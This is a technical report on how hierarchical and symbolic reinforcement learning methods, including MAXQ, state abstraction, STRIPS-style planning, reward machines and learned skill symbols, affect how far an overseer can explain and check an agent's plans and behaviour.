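| Current task | Choice | Value of the choice, $V$ | Completion value, $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
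| Root | Get | −2 | 12 |
| Get | Navigate to Red | −1 | −1 |
| Navigate to Red | Move north | −1 | 0 |

The total is the cost of the move north plus the three completion values: $-1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10$.

### Reading the split value as an explanation

An ordinary table of action values would give the move north a single figure, 10. The split version also shows that the taxi moves north to reach Red, where it will collect the passenger, and that the rest of the job after the pickup is worth 12.

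The split also helps to explain why the agent rejected an alternative. If the taxi moved south instead, and the way was clear, it would then need two more moves to reach Red. The completion value in the bottom row would be −2 instead of 0, which would reduce the total to 8, and the other values would stay the same. The agent therefore rejected south because it is a longer way to Red, and the delivery did not affect the choice.

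This kind of explanation is likely to be faithful, because the agent uses these values to choose its actions. But the values are estimates, and they are unreliable for choices the agent has rarely tried. Dietterich notes that the taxi learns little about putting the passenger down anywhere except the four marked locations, because it rarely tries to. An explanation of why it didn't let the passenger out somewhere else may therefore rest on a poor estimate.

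The other complication arises when the designer adds artificial rewards or penalties, called pseudo-rewards, for the ways a subtask can end. The learning algorithm then keeps two sets of completion values. The first includes the pseudo-rewards and guides choices within the subtask, while the second leaves them out and measures the real reward the agent can expect. An explanation of a choice within the subtask has to use the first set, or it may give reasons that did not determine the choice.

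### What each subtask can ignore

Without state abstraction, MAXQ is wasteful. An ordinary table for the taxi needs $500 \times 6 = 3{,}000$ values, and the task tree needs 14,000. If each subtask ignores what it doesn't need, the total falls to 632:

| Part of the tree | Values without state abstraction | Values with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for single actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
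| Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

Navigate can leave out the passenger, because the route to a location is the same whether or not someone is in the taxi. It needs only one value for each combination of the taxi's square, the target and the move, which makes $25 \times 4 \times 4 = 400$ values.

When Root calls Get, the reward after Get finishes doesn't depend on where the taxi started, because Get always ends with the taxi at the passenger's location and the passenger on board. That reward depends only on where the passenger was waiting and wants to go, which gives $4 \times 4 = 16$ values.

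That saving is possible only when rewards are not discounted. With discounting, a long drive to the passenger reduces the value of everything that follows, so Root's state would have to include the taxi's position. The same applies to the three stages in the grid. If the grid's reward were not discounted, every state from which the agent could reach the exit would be worth 1, and the agent could safely ignore its position when choosing an option.

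In a version of the task where moves sometimes went astray and passengers sometimes changed their destination, MAXQ without state abstraction learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning. With state abstraction, it reached the best performance the task tree allows in about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as Q-learning needed to reach the same level. MAXQ can need more memory than an ordinary table when there is no irrelevant information to ignore. In one large maze of this kind, it needed 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for the table, but still learned about ten times faster.

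### How a neat task tree can make behaviour worse

Any task tree limits what an agent can do. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns as much reward as any other policy that fits the tree. MAXQ is designed for recursive optimality, a weaker condition in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The designer creates one subtask for leaving the room and another for reaching the goal. If the "leave the room" subtask treats both doors as equally good, the robot learns to take the nearer one. A robot that is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper door will then take the lower door and need eight moves in total,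 instead of six through the upper door.

Both subtasks work perfectly, and the mistake is in how the designer separated them. An observer who assumed the robot was choosing sensibly overall might conclude that the goal was close to the lower door.

The designer can correct this with pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. But these values are right only for this goal, so if the goal moves, the robot has to relearn how to leave the room. Without them, the subtask can ignore the goal's position and be reused, because it takes no account of what happens after the robot leaves. Methods that achieve hierarchical optimality have to include that information in the subtask, and in general they lose the state abstraction that makes MAXQ efficient.

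A badly chosen ending for a subtask can do more damage. Suppose the robot can also move west, back into the first room, and the designer counts the subtask in the second room as successful when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most cells a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it and repeats the process forever, with every subtask recorded in its trace as a success.

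The best policy that fits a task tree may still fall short of the best policy overall. For example, if the passenger changes destination on the way, a taxi that has committed to its current subtask responds too slowly. When Dietterich let the taxi choose again from the top of the tree after every action, it reached optimal performance. But as with interrupted options, an observer who knows the current subtask can then no longer tell how long the agent will pursue it.

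### What a safe grouping can hide from an overseer

All of these guarantees concern the agent's reward. In the earlier example, a vase stands between the key and the door. If the reward doesn't depend on the vase and the agent can walk over it freely, a state with an intact vase and the same state with a broken one have identical rewards and identical transitions between groups. Even bisimulation, the strictest criterion, allows them to share a group. The loss bound is then zero, but the abstract states don't show whether the vase is broken.

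The criteria keep a fact only if it affects reward. Dietterich discusses a taxi that receives a penalty of 20 if it runs out of fuel. Fuel should not affect the route to a given location, but Navigate cannot safely ignore it, because the penalty arrives during a move. If the designer assigns the penalty to Root instead, Navigate can leave fuel out. The agent still considers fuel when it decides whether to refuel, but an overseer who looked only at Navigate would see the same values for a full tank and a nearly empty one.

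One solution is to make the grouping preserve what the overseer cares about as well as what the agent is rewarded for. Han and Tschiatschek's method offers a way to do this. It describes each option by its successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of chosen features while the option runs, and groups states only if their options have similar totals. If "the vase is broken" is one of the features and the tolerance is small, states with broken and intact vases must be in separate groups, whatever the reward. The overseer still has to think of the vase beforehand, and each extra feature can split the groups further, making the description longer and harder to read.

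## Symbolic plans above a learning agent

Symbolic planning describes how an agent gets from one stage, such as "needs the key", to the next, which grouping states into stages does not explain. A designer describes the world in named facts, and each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of these actions that reaches the goal.

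A person can read a symbolic plan before the agent acts. In a learning agent, however, a trained policy carries out each step, so the plan is accurate only if each policy does what its step describes.

### Operators and plans

A symbol is a named condition that is either true or false in each state, such as "the door is open". The set of true symbols is an abstract state. An operator describes an action by its preconditions $P$, which must all be true beforehand, and by its effects. The add effects $E^+$ become true and the delete effects $E^-$ become false. If $s$ is the set of true symbols and contains all of $P$, the operator leads to

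$$s' = (s \setminus E^-) \cup E^+$$

This format comes from STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. The grid with the key, the door and the exit needs four operators:

| Operator | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | Left of the wall, key on the floor | Has the key | Key on the floor |
| Unlock the door and go through | Left of the wall, has the key | Door open, right of the wall | Left of the wall |
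| Walk through the open door | Left of the wall, door open | Right of the wall | Left of the wall |
| Go to the exit | Right of the wall | At the exit | None |

The option "go through the door" could start if the agent had the key or if the door was open. It becomes two operators here, because an operator's preconditions must all hold at once.

At the start, "left of the wall" and "key on the floor" are true, and the goal is "at the exit". Only "go to the exit" achieves the goal, and it requires the agent to be right of the wall. Two operators would get the agent there, but the door is locked, so the agent needs the key to unlock it. The plan is to fetch the key, then unlock the door and go through, then go to the exit.

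A reader can look up the reason for every step in this plan. For example, the agent fetches the key because the next operator requires it. A reader can also change the starting facts and plan again. If the door is already open, the shortest plan has two steps and leaves out the key.

An operator also implies that the symbols it does not mention stay unchanged. If the designer adds the symbol "vase intact", the operator for unlocking the door implies that the vase survives. A policy that makes the agent walk over the vase then contradicts the operator, and an automatic check can detect this, which it could not do without the symbol.

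### Planning in levels

A planner that considers every condition at once can spend most of its effort on details. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) introduced ABSTRIPS, a version of STRIPS that plans in several passes. Each precondition has a level of importance, called its criticality. On the first pass, ABSTRIPS looks for a plan that satisfies only the most critical preconditions. It then considers the next most critical ones, adds steps to satisfy them, and continues until the plan satisfies every precondition. If it can't complete the plan at one level, it returns to the level above and looks for a different plan.

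In the grid, which side of the wall the agent is on could be treated as critical, and the key as a detail. The first pass produces "unlock the door and go through, then go to the exit". The second pass adds "fetch the key" at the front, because unlocking the door requires the key. A reader can stop at whichever level is detailed enough.

ABSTRIPS builds these levels from the operators, and treats a precondition as a detail if a short plan can satisfy it. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* shows that this assumes the details are independent, and that ABSTRIPS can make planning slower when they are not. Suppose the agent needed both a key and a lamp to go through the door but could carry only one object. A short plan can satisfy either condition on its own, so ABSTRIPS would treat both as details and would detect the conflict only after building the rest of the plan around the door.

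A hierarchical task network starts from tasks instead of conditions. The agent can carry out a primitive task directly, as it would an operator. For each compound task, the designer supplies one or more methods, which split it into smaller tasks and may fix their order. The planner applies methods until only primitive tasks remain. For the task "leave the building", one method might apply when the door is locked and another when it is open. Dietterich's MAXQ uses a similar tree of tasks, but the agent learns which subtask to choose instead of following a combination prescribed by a method.

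Task networks keep long plans readable because every step falls under a task that a person has named, but they can be worse than chains of operators at explaining individual steps. A step in a chain of operators is there because it achieves something that a later step or the goal requires, while a step in a task network may be there only because a method includes it. For example, if every method for leaving the building began with "ring the bell", every plan for leaving would too, and a reader could not tell from the plan what the bell was for.

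### Abstract plans that fail in detail

Ignoring some preconditions never removes a solution, so any task with a detailed plan also has an abstract one, but a task with an abstract plan may not have a detailed one. An abstraction has the downward refinement property if, whenever a task has a detailed plan, the planner can turn every abstract plan for that task into a detailed one.

Suppose the wall in the grid also has a hatch in the bottom row, and the abstract operator "climb through the hatch" requires only that the agent be left of the wall. The shortest abstract plan is now to climb through the hatch and go to the exit. But the hatch has rusted shut, and the abstract symbols do not represent this. The plan cannot be carried out even though the task can still be solved through the door, so this abstraction lacks the downward refinement property. An agent that discovers the problem only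 on arrival has wasted four moves and still needs 15, and anyone who approved the plan beforehand approved an impossible plan.

According to *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), this property can rarely be guaranteed in real planning problems. Bacchus and Yang, who introduced it in 1994, therefore studied abstract plans that succeed only with some probability $p$. If the attempts are independent, a planner needs to try $1/p$ abstract plans on average. Their planner favours abstractions with a high $p$.

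Designers can get stronger guarantees when they can describe the detailed actions in logic. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) identifies conditions under which a planner can work out each high-level action separately and still guarantee that the whole plan will reach its goal. Verifying these conditions requires proofs from a theory of the detailed actions. Such proofs are rarely available for a neural network trained by trial and error, so designers of learning agents usually have to test their abstract plans instead.

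### Reward machines

Symbols can also guide learning without a planner. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a task as a finite automaton, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events occur. A labelling function $L$ detects the events in each move. In the simplest version, the machine's current state $u_t$ and the detected events determine its next state and the reward:

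$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u\big(u_t, L(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})\big), \qquad R_{t+1} = \delta_r\big(u_t, L(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})\big)$$

One of their machines rewards an agent for bringing coffee to an office, and ends the run without a reward if the agent steps on a decoration. A machine for the grid can protect the vase in the same way:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
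| Needs the key | Picks up the key | Has the key | 0 |
| Has the key | Passes the door | Beyond the wall | 0 |
| Beyond the wall | Reaches the exit | End | 1 |
| Any of these | Breaks the vase | End | 0 |

The machine stays in its current state if none of the listed events occurs. In the 15-move log from the start of the report, the agent picks up the key on the sixth move, and the machine changes to "has the key". On the eighth move the agent walks over the vase, and the run ends with a reward of 0. If the agent instead goes right twice before going down, it avoids the vase, passes the door on the eleventh move and earns the reward of 1 on the fifteenth.

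The machine's state also works as a memory. In the coffee task, the agent's position alone does not show whether it has collected the coffee, but its position and the machine's state together do. A finite machine can represent sequences, loops and alternatives, though it cannot count without limit.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare two ways of learning with a reward machine. The first trains a separate option for each transition between machine states, and a high-level policy chooses among them. In the grid, this would produce the three familiar options. The second trains a single policy that takes the machine's state as an input. After every move, this method also calculates what would have happened if the machine had been in each of its other states, and learns from those results. An agent that reaches the office before it has the coffee can therefore still learn the route to use once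 it does.

They tested both on a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints, which had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Each lap earned a reward of 1,000, minus a small penalty for force. Over 20 runs, the single policy averaged about nine laps by the end of training and the separate options about six. A standard learning algorithm without either technique did no better than random after 30 million steps.

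The options did worse because each was trained only to reach the next point. With them, the robot ran at full speed, overshot and had to turn round, while the single policy slowed it down in advance. MAXQ has the same weakness, where a robot leaves a room by the nearer door even if the other door is closer to the goal. In a second task, the robot had to run through a series of points without turning. The separate options did best there, and the robot reached the final point in under 90 steps.

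The label "run to the far point" describes the slower agent more completely than the faster one, because it omits that the faster agent is already preparing to turn. In both cases, the machine describes the task and not the policy. For example, an agent is in the state "needs the key" whether it is on its way to the key or standing still in a corner.

Even the rewards in the machine may differ from those used in training. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried reward shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning without changing which policies are best. In the coffee task, shaping gives the agent 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, although the machine lists a reward of 0. The added reward does not make breaking decorations worthwhile, because an agent that waited forever would collect the same total, but a reader who saw only the machine would not know the agent received it.

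### One skill for each symbolic effect

One way to combine planning and learning is to train a policy for each operator. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Athalye and colleagues, 2022) does this for simulated robots. The designer supplies the symbols, and the system learns the operators and policies from demonstrations. It cuts each demonstration wherever a symbol about contact changes, for instance when the robot grasps a stick. Pieces with the same effects form one skill. The skill's preconditions are the relevant symbols that were true at the start of every piece. Its policy is a neural network trained to imitate the actions in those pieces.

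Each skill also has a sampler, which proposes detailed states in which the skill's effects would be true. This matters because a symbol can cover situations that differ in important ways. For example, the robot has to press buttons, some of which it can reach only with the stick. "The robot is holding the stick" is true whether it holds the stick near the end or further up, but it can reach further when it holds the stick near the end.

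An outer search uses the operators to produce abstract plans. For each plan, an inner search draws detailed targets from the samplers and runs the policies in a simulator. If a step fails, the inner search tries other targets, and if those fail too, the outer search supplies another plan. In one example, the first plan is to press both buttons by hand, but one is out of reach. A later plan uses the stick. The first attempt at that plan causes a collision, and the second works.

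Silver and colleagues tested the method in four environments, with 50 new tasks in each and 10 repetitions of the experiment. They compared it with a single network that imitated the demonstrations without separate skills or planning. After 1,000 demonstrations, the average success rates were:

| Environment | Learned skills with planning | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks over targets | 99.4% | 4.6% |
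| Opening doors to reach a room | 98.8% | 9.2% |
| Pressing buttons, with a stick available | 83.6% | 0.2% |
| Making and pouring coffee | 98.0% | 23.8% |

The comparison exaggerates the value of symbols, because the planner had an exact simulator and the imitating network did not. Limiting the planner to one abstract plan is more informative. With that limit, the planner still did well with blocks and doors, where the first plan usually works. In the coffee environment, the first plan never rotates the pot, so it fails whenever the handle is out of reach. No symbol represents which way the pot is facing, so this problem cannot be detected from the abstract plan.

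### What an overseer can check in advance

With a plan of this kind, an overseer can see the intended steps and ask what each one is for. The overseer can also have a program reject any plan in which "vase intact" becomes false. An ordinary policy network provides no such plan to inspect, because it produces one action at a time. A simulator strengthens the check by showing the detailed movements, including effects missing from the operators' definitions.

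These are advantages in principle. In their experiments, Toro Icarte, Silver and their colleagues measured how well agents performed, not whether people understood the agents or caught more mistakes.

The checks are also only as reliable as the operators. *SkillWrapper* (2025) distinguishes between a sound symbolic model, in which the real skills can produce every transition, and a complete one, which lets the planner find an abstract plan whenever the task has a solution. The operator for the rusted hatch makes the model of the grid unsound. Leaving out "walk through the open door" would make it incomplete, because the planner would find no plan when the door was open and the key had disappeared. An unsound model is more dangerous than an incomplete one for someone approving plans, because it produces plans that look fine but fail when carried out.

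Preconditions and effects also describe only the beginning and end of a skill. *Symskill* (2025) adds maintenance conditions, which must hold throughout. If "door closed" were a maintenance condition, a skill that opened the door and shut it again would violate it.

### When a skill does not match its operator

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a plan can be from what the agent needs. The system learns to play Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which finding a diamond requires a long chain of tools and materials. A language model reads the game's manual and proposes operators, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each. After the first successful runs, the language model compares each operator with what happened and corrects it.

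The agent collected a diamond in 88.2% of runs, compared with 46.9% for the best alternative. The alternatives earned equal rewards for every achievement in the game, so they also trained on skills unrelated to diamonds.

The first set of operators implied that the agent needed 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before looking for a diamond, when it actually needed 9, 5 and 1. The plan looked reasonable, and the agent succeeded in 67.3% of runs even without corrections, so neither reading the plan nor watching the outcome would have exposed the error.

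Underestimates reduced success more. When the researchers made a crafting table require three wood but left the operator at two, success fell to 0.7%. Correcting the operator restored it to 86.7%.

A flexible policy can hide this kind of mistake. Zabounidis and colleagues describe a case in which making a pickaxe takes three iron but the plan supplies only two. Occasionally the policy succeeds anyway by collecting more iron nearby. Someone who compared only the start and end of those runs would conclude that two iron is enough, so the system also examines every intermediate state.

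Skills can also have harmful effects that their operators leave out. In this system, a skill ends when its add effects are true, and nothing checks the delete effects. A policy for collecting iron could succeed while leaving the agent badly injured next to an enemy, because "has iron" does not cover health or enemies. The system reduces this problem by training skills in sequence, so that a skill loses reward if it leaves the next one in a bad position. This protects whatever later skills depend on, but not other things the agent could damage, such as a vase.

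A correct plan may still leave out things that help. The researchers also tested their system on Craftax, the full version of the game, which has nine floors. The plan omits fighting on the surface because reaching the dungeon doesn't require it. Agents trained on every achievement learned to fight along the way, and the best of them entered the dungeon in 96.5% of runs, compared with 58.4% for the agent that followed the plan.

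### The cost of symbols and detectors

Someone has to choose the symbols and provide a way to detect them. A game can report exactly what an agent is carrying, but a robot has to infer it from sensors. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show how unreliable this can be even with good sensors. Their example is an office of 108 cells, two of which have coffee. A sensor detects coffee correctly 99% of the time, and correctly reports its absence 99% of the time. If every cell is equally likely, the probability that there is coffee when the sensor reports it is

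$$\frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 106} \approx 0.65$$

Coffee is so rare that about a third of all detections are false alarms from the other 106 cells. If a trace recorded "got the coffee" after each detection, that entry would often be wrong, and so would every later entry that depended on it.

Parac and colleagues' method keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine instead of assuming that every detection is correct. It also learns the machine from noisy records, and it performed about as well as methods with handwritten machines. The designer still has to list the possible events, and the method assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded.

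The choice of symbols limits the plans built on them. Silver and colleagues would not expect their method to beat approaches without symbols if the symbols were random or meaningless. Zabounidis and colleagues can write operators only in terms that their game already tracks. Some agents can derive symbols from their own skills, so the designer does not have to choose them, but these symbols do not come with names people understand.

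## Building symbols from the skills an agent has

Designers who write symbols by hand have no reliable way of knowing whether they chose the right ones. Silver and colleagues start with given symbols and learn skills to match. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, instead start with a set of options and determine which symbols an agent needs to plan with them. They conclude that the agent needs symbols for where each option can start and where it can end.

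If the options are suitable and the agent knows these sets exactly, it can use the symbols to determine correctly whether any plan will work. The construction doesn't ensure that a person would recognise the symbols.

### Start sets and end sets

Konidaris and colleagues define a symbol as the name of a set of states, together with a test for whether a given state is in that set. For example, the symbol "the door is open" names the set of all states in which the door is open, whatever else is true.

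Suppose an agent could be in any state of a set $Z$, and a plan tells it to run option $o_1$ and then option $o_2$. It can be certain of starting $o_1$ only if every state in $Z$ belongs to that option's initiation set. Afterwards it could be in any state that $o_1$ can lead to, a set called the image:

$$\mathrm{Im}(Z, o_1) = \{\, s' \mid p(s' \mid s, o_1) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in Z \,\}$$

The agent can be certain of starting $o_2$ only if the whole image lies inside the second initiation set. The plan is therefore feasible exactly when

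$$Z \subseteq \mathcal{I}_{o_1} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Im}(Z, o_1) \subseteq \mathcal{I}_{o_2}$$

Each further option adds another condition of the same kind. The goal can be treated as a final option that can start only in goal states. An agent that can represent every initiation set and compute every image can therefore check any plan. It needs both abilities, because any test that gave different answers would be wrong about some plan.

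Images can be very hard to compute, because where an option ends may depend on where it started. But many skills always end in the same small set of states, called the effect set. The agent can then draw an arrow from one option to another whenever the effect set of the first lies inside the initiation set of the second, and any path along the arrows is a feasible plan.

In the grid with the key, the door and the exit, "fetch the key" always ends in the key's cell with the key in hand. "Go through the door" can start there and ends in the first cell beyond the wall, where "go to the exit" can start. Arrows from each skill to the next give the familiar three-step plan.

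Some options that can end in different places can be split into simple ones. For example, "walk through the door you are facing" can lead to many rooms, but a separate option for each door leads to only one.

### Skills that change only part of the world

A robot that picks up a cup leaves most of the room unchanged. Konidaris and colleagues therefore list the variables that each option changes and assume the others stay the same. Variables that always change under the same options form a factor. In simple cases, the agent needs one symbol for each factor that an option sets.

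In the grid, every option changes the agent's position, only fetching the key changes the key, and only unlocking the door changes the door. The options then produce five symbols: "in the key's cell", "has the key", "in the first cell beyond the wall", "door open" and "at the exit". The handwritten operators for the same grid used "left of the wall" and "right of the wall", which don't appear here because no option can end in just any cell on one side of the wall.

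False symbols can also mislead a reader. In this construction, the true symbols narrow down which state the agent may be in, and the false ones add no information. For example, if "has the key" is false, the agent may still have the key.

Konidaris and colleagues first applied the method to a simulated playroom, where an agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker over objects such as buttons and a bell. The agent has 20 options and perceives the room as 33 numbers. The method produced 20 symbols from handwritten sets of the states where each option can start and end, and a standard planner used those symbols to find a 13-step plan in under 3 milliseconds.

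### When outcomes are uncertain

Sets that the agent learned from experience did not work as well. Moving the hand to a button leaves it within 0.05 units of the button, which is as close as it must be to press it. In one learned start set the limit was about 0.046, but in a learned end set for a similar movement it was about 0.050. This mismatch is enough to make the planner reject a plan that works, because part of the end set lies outside the start set.

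The solution is to ask how likely a plan is to work. The start set becomes a classifier that estimates the probability that the option can start in a given state. The end set becomes a probability distribution over the states where the agent may find itself. If $Z_{j-1}$ is the distribution before the $j$-th option, the probability that the agent can run all $n$ options is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \int P(s \in \mathcal{I}_{o_j})\, Z_{j-1}(s)\, ds$$

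Suppose the agent drops the key on one attempt in ten. The planner that requires guaranteed outcomes would reject the three-step plan, while this formula gives it a 0.9 probability of success. That probability is only for the fixed sequence, so it doesn't include retries.

### The Treasure Game

Konidaris and colleagues tested the probabilistic version in the Treasure Game, a small platform game with ladders, doors, handles and a lock. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door, take the treasure and return to the top of the screen. Nine numbers describe the state, including the positions of the agent, the key and the treasure. The researchers supplied nine options, such as "go left", "climb the ladder" and "jump right", and the agent built its own symbols in five steps:

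1. It ran 100 randomly chosen options in a row and repeated this 40 times, for a total of 4,000 option runs. It recorded the states before and after each run, the reward, and which options could start.
2. It divided each option according to which variables had changed and where the option had ended. If two groups began in similar states, it merged them into one option with several possible outcomes. This turned the nine options into 39.
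3. For each of these, it trained a classifier for the start set and estimated a probability distribution for each outcome.
4. It sorted the variables into 7 factors and, after removing duplicates, had 30 symbols.
5. It combined the symbols into 345 operators with probabilities and passed them to a standard planner.

The shortest solution takes 42 options, or about 3,800 single actions. The planner needed 181 milliseconds to compute a policy for the whole task, and 35 milliseconds for one that only obtains the key.

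Some operators captured the game's uncertainty well. The agent estimated that pulling a handle works 79.5% of the time, close to the true 80%. Many others described impossible situations. For example, the agent learned that it could climb down the top ladder from any high enough position, because it had never been that high anywhere else. These impossible cases don't harm planning, but a person checking the 345 operators would have to work out which ones matter.

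Random exploration is also wasteful. Andersen and Konidaris (2017) had the agent explore where its symbolic model was most uncertain, which worked better than random or greedy exploration in the same game.

### What the symbols mean to a person

The planner's output contains names like "symbol28" and "symbol29". To find out what these mean, the researchers drew sample states from each symbol's distribution and looked at them. Together, the two symbols place the agent on top of a concrete block: one describes its horizontal position and the other its height. The game represents holding the key by moving it to the bottom right corner of the screen, so the symbol a person would call "has the key" describes the key's position.

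A similar gap appeared when Konidaris and colleagues had a real robot move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. After 167 skill runs, the robot had 12 operators, and a planner found each of two test plans in 5 milliseconds or less. In one plan, the robot first opened the cooler and then left without the bottle. This follows from the operators, under which the robot cannot open the cupboard while holding something and so has to open it before fetching the bottle.

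To follow that explanation, a reader has to translate the symbols. The symbol that effectively means "not holding anything" describes the arms in their resting position. No symbol means "the bottle is in the cupboard", because the bottle must be there if it is in neither the cooler nor the gripper. Omitting that symbol is efficient for the planner, but the reader has to infer where the bottle is.

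Errors are also hard to recognise from the operators alone, and telling them from real risks requires the original recordings. One operator gives a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard flips its light switch, but that figure came from a flaw in the compressed sensor data. Another gives an 8% chance that the cooler stays shut, which is a real risk because the lid once bounced closed.

The symbols also change with the skills. Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot that can drive to the middle of each wall of a room, and so needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If it instead follows the walls and stops at corners, it needs symbols for the corners. A person who had learned the first set of symbols would have to learn another, even though the room is the same.

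The robot's vocabulary could leave out a vase on its route. Because the robot had many sensor values, it kept mainly those that helped predict when a skill could start. If no skill depended on the vase, the operators would probably not include breaking it. The Treasure Game agent looked for changes in every variable, so it would have recorded a broken vase as an effect if the vase had been part of the state.

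### The skill-symbol loop

Once the agent has symbols, it can treat them as the states of a smaller problem, with its skills as the actions. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) proposes that the agent then learn new skills within that smaller problem, build symbols for those skills, and repeat.

His example is a robot that moves an apple between two boxes. It starts with five skills: moving its gripper above either box, positioning its fingers around the apple, grasping and releasing. In the first symbolic problem, the robot discovers that grasping always follows positioning the fingers, so it merges them into "grab the apple". In the next, it learns "swap the apple", a skill that moves the apple from whichever box holds it to the other. The top level then has that one action and two symbols, one for each box.

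To solve a new problem, the agent looks for a plan at the highest level that can express the problem and moves down if it finds none. For example, the top level has no state for holding the apple, so a task that ends with the apple in the gripper needs a lower level. This search can make some problems slower to solve, because the agent may try every higher level before planning in single actions.

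Each abstract action is a skill the agent already has, so the agent can carry out any abstract plan without replanning. An agent that had never managed to climb through the rusted hatch would have no abstract action for doing so. Plans are guaranteed to work only if the start and end sets are correct, and a learning agent knows these sets only approximately.

*Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues, 2019) combines automatic skill learning with the construction of symbols. In the main example, an agent can light six bulbs by touching them, and touching the sixth also switches off the others. With a standard decision-tree classifier, the method produced one symbol for each lit bulb and none for a bulb that was off. Such classifiers search for the simplest way to tell states apart and can leave out part of what a skill does.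 The symbols therefore depend on the learning algorithm as well as on the skills, and the researchers developed another method that describes the sets of states more tightly.

### Learning predicates from demonstrations and interaction

The original construction needs separate symbols for every object and place, so a robot would have to relearn the effects of "pick up" for each new cup. More recent systems learn predicates, which are symbols with slots for objects, such as "x is on y". Two of these systems show how much a predicate's source affects whether people can understand it.

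*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) presents a system that learns both symbols and skills from demonstrations. It first generates candidate predicates by clustering object features, such as the position of one cube relative to another. It then selects a set that divides the demonstrations into small steps without making the operators too complex. With these predicates, it learns operators and skills much as Silver and colleagues' system does.

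In three simulated environments with a robot arm, the method needed less data than the alternatives and generalised better. Keller and colleagues also claim that it makes the system easier to interpret, which is plausible because a person can check what a predicate measures and which objects it concerns. The preconditions call for more caution, because the method treats anything that happened to be true before every demonstration of a step as a requirement.

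In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) learn symbols without demonstrations. Their robot picks up and places objects at random, and a neural network learns to predict how the objects will move. Part of the network can pass on only zeros and ones, which serve as symbols for objects and the relations between them. The symbols are useful for prediction, but nobody has assigned them meanings.

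Objects with the same symbols may still behave differently, so each operator lists several outcomes and how often each occurred. The system creates many versions of the planning problem by sampling one outcome for each operator, and a standard planner solves them. A second network, which isn't restricted to zeros and ones, predicts where each plan would leave the objects, starting with the plan that the planner found most often. The system accepts the first plan that should end close enough to the goal. If none does, it searches for a plan using the second network alone.

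The method outperformed purely symbolic planning on tasks with several objects, and it matched the success of searching with detailed predictions while using a fraction of the computation. An overseer can still read a plan from the detailed search as a list of objects to pick up and places to put them. However, that plan has no symbolic preconditions or effects to explain its steps, and the system uses this search on the problems its symbols could not solve.

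### Symbols as a shared language

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati and colleagues (2021) argue that AI systems need symbols to communicate with people, whether or not they reason with symbols. They note that symbols a system learns for itself, as in the work of Konidaris and colleagues, may not make sense to people. They propose giving AI systems a symbolic interface in human terms, so that people can offer advice and receive explanations. Zabounidis and colleagues give examples of such terms from a game, where players already understand conditions like "has five wood" and "has placed a table".

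*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to explain an agent's plan in a vocabulary that the user supplies. The user suggests an alternative plan, and the system explains why it would fail or be worse than the agent's. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, a user might ask why the agent jumps over a skull instead of walking left. The explanation is that the agent can move left only if there is no skull on its left.

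To find such an answer, the system trains a classifier to detect each of the user's concepts. It lists the concepts that were absent when the action failed, then samples nearby states where the action succeeds. If a concept is absent from one of those states, the action doesn't require it, so the system removes it. If no concepts remain, the system reports that the vocabulary is incomplete. The full version uses probabilities because classifiers make mistakes. It found the correct condition in every test, though in one case with a probability of only 0.51, because the concept was true in most states.

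The researchers then tested the explanations on people playing a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which players had to turn on a switch before they could push. Whenever a player broke this rule, the game showed an explanation and restarted. Players who saw the missing condition in words finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw an image highlighting the areas an agent would focus on. The written explanation practically stated the hidden rule, so a large difference is not surprising. The study also measured people's understanding of the game rather than of an agent.

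### When the vocabulary doesn't fit

A vocabulary that people understand can still misdescribe what is going on. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from users' concepts could easily reinforce what those users already believe. Their check for an incomplete vocabulary catches only cases where no concept fits.

Suppose a lamp in the grid lights up whenever the agent picks up the key, and the user's vocabulary includes "the lamp is on" but not "has the key". The lamp is on in every state where the agent can unlock the door, so the system would explain that the door requires the lamp. Further samples would not correct this, because the lamp is always on when the agent has the key and off when it doesn't. Someone would have to switch the lamp on by hand while the agent lacks the key and see that the door stays locked.

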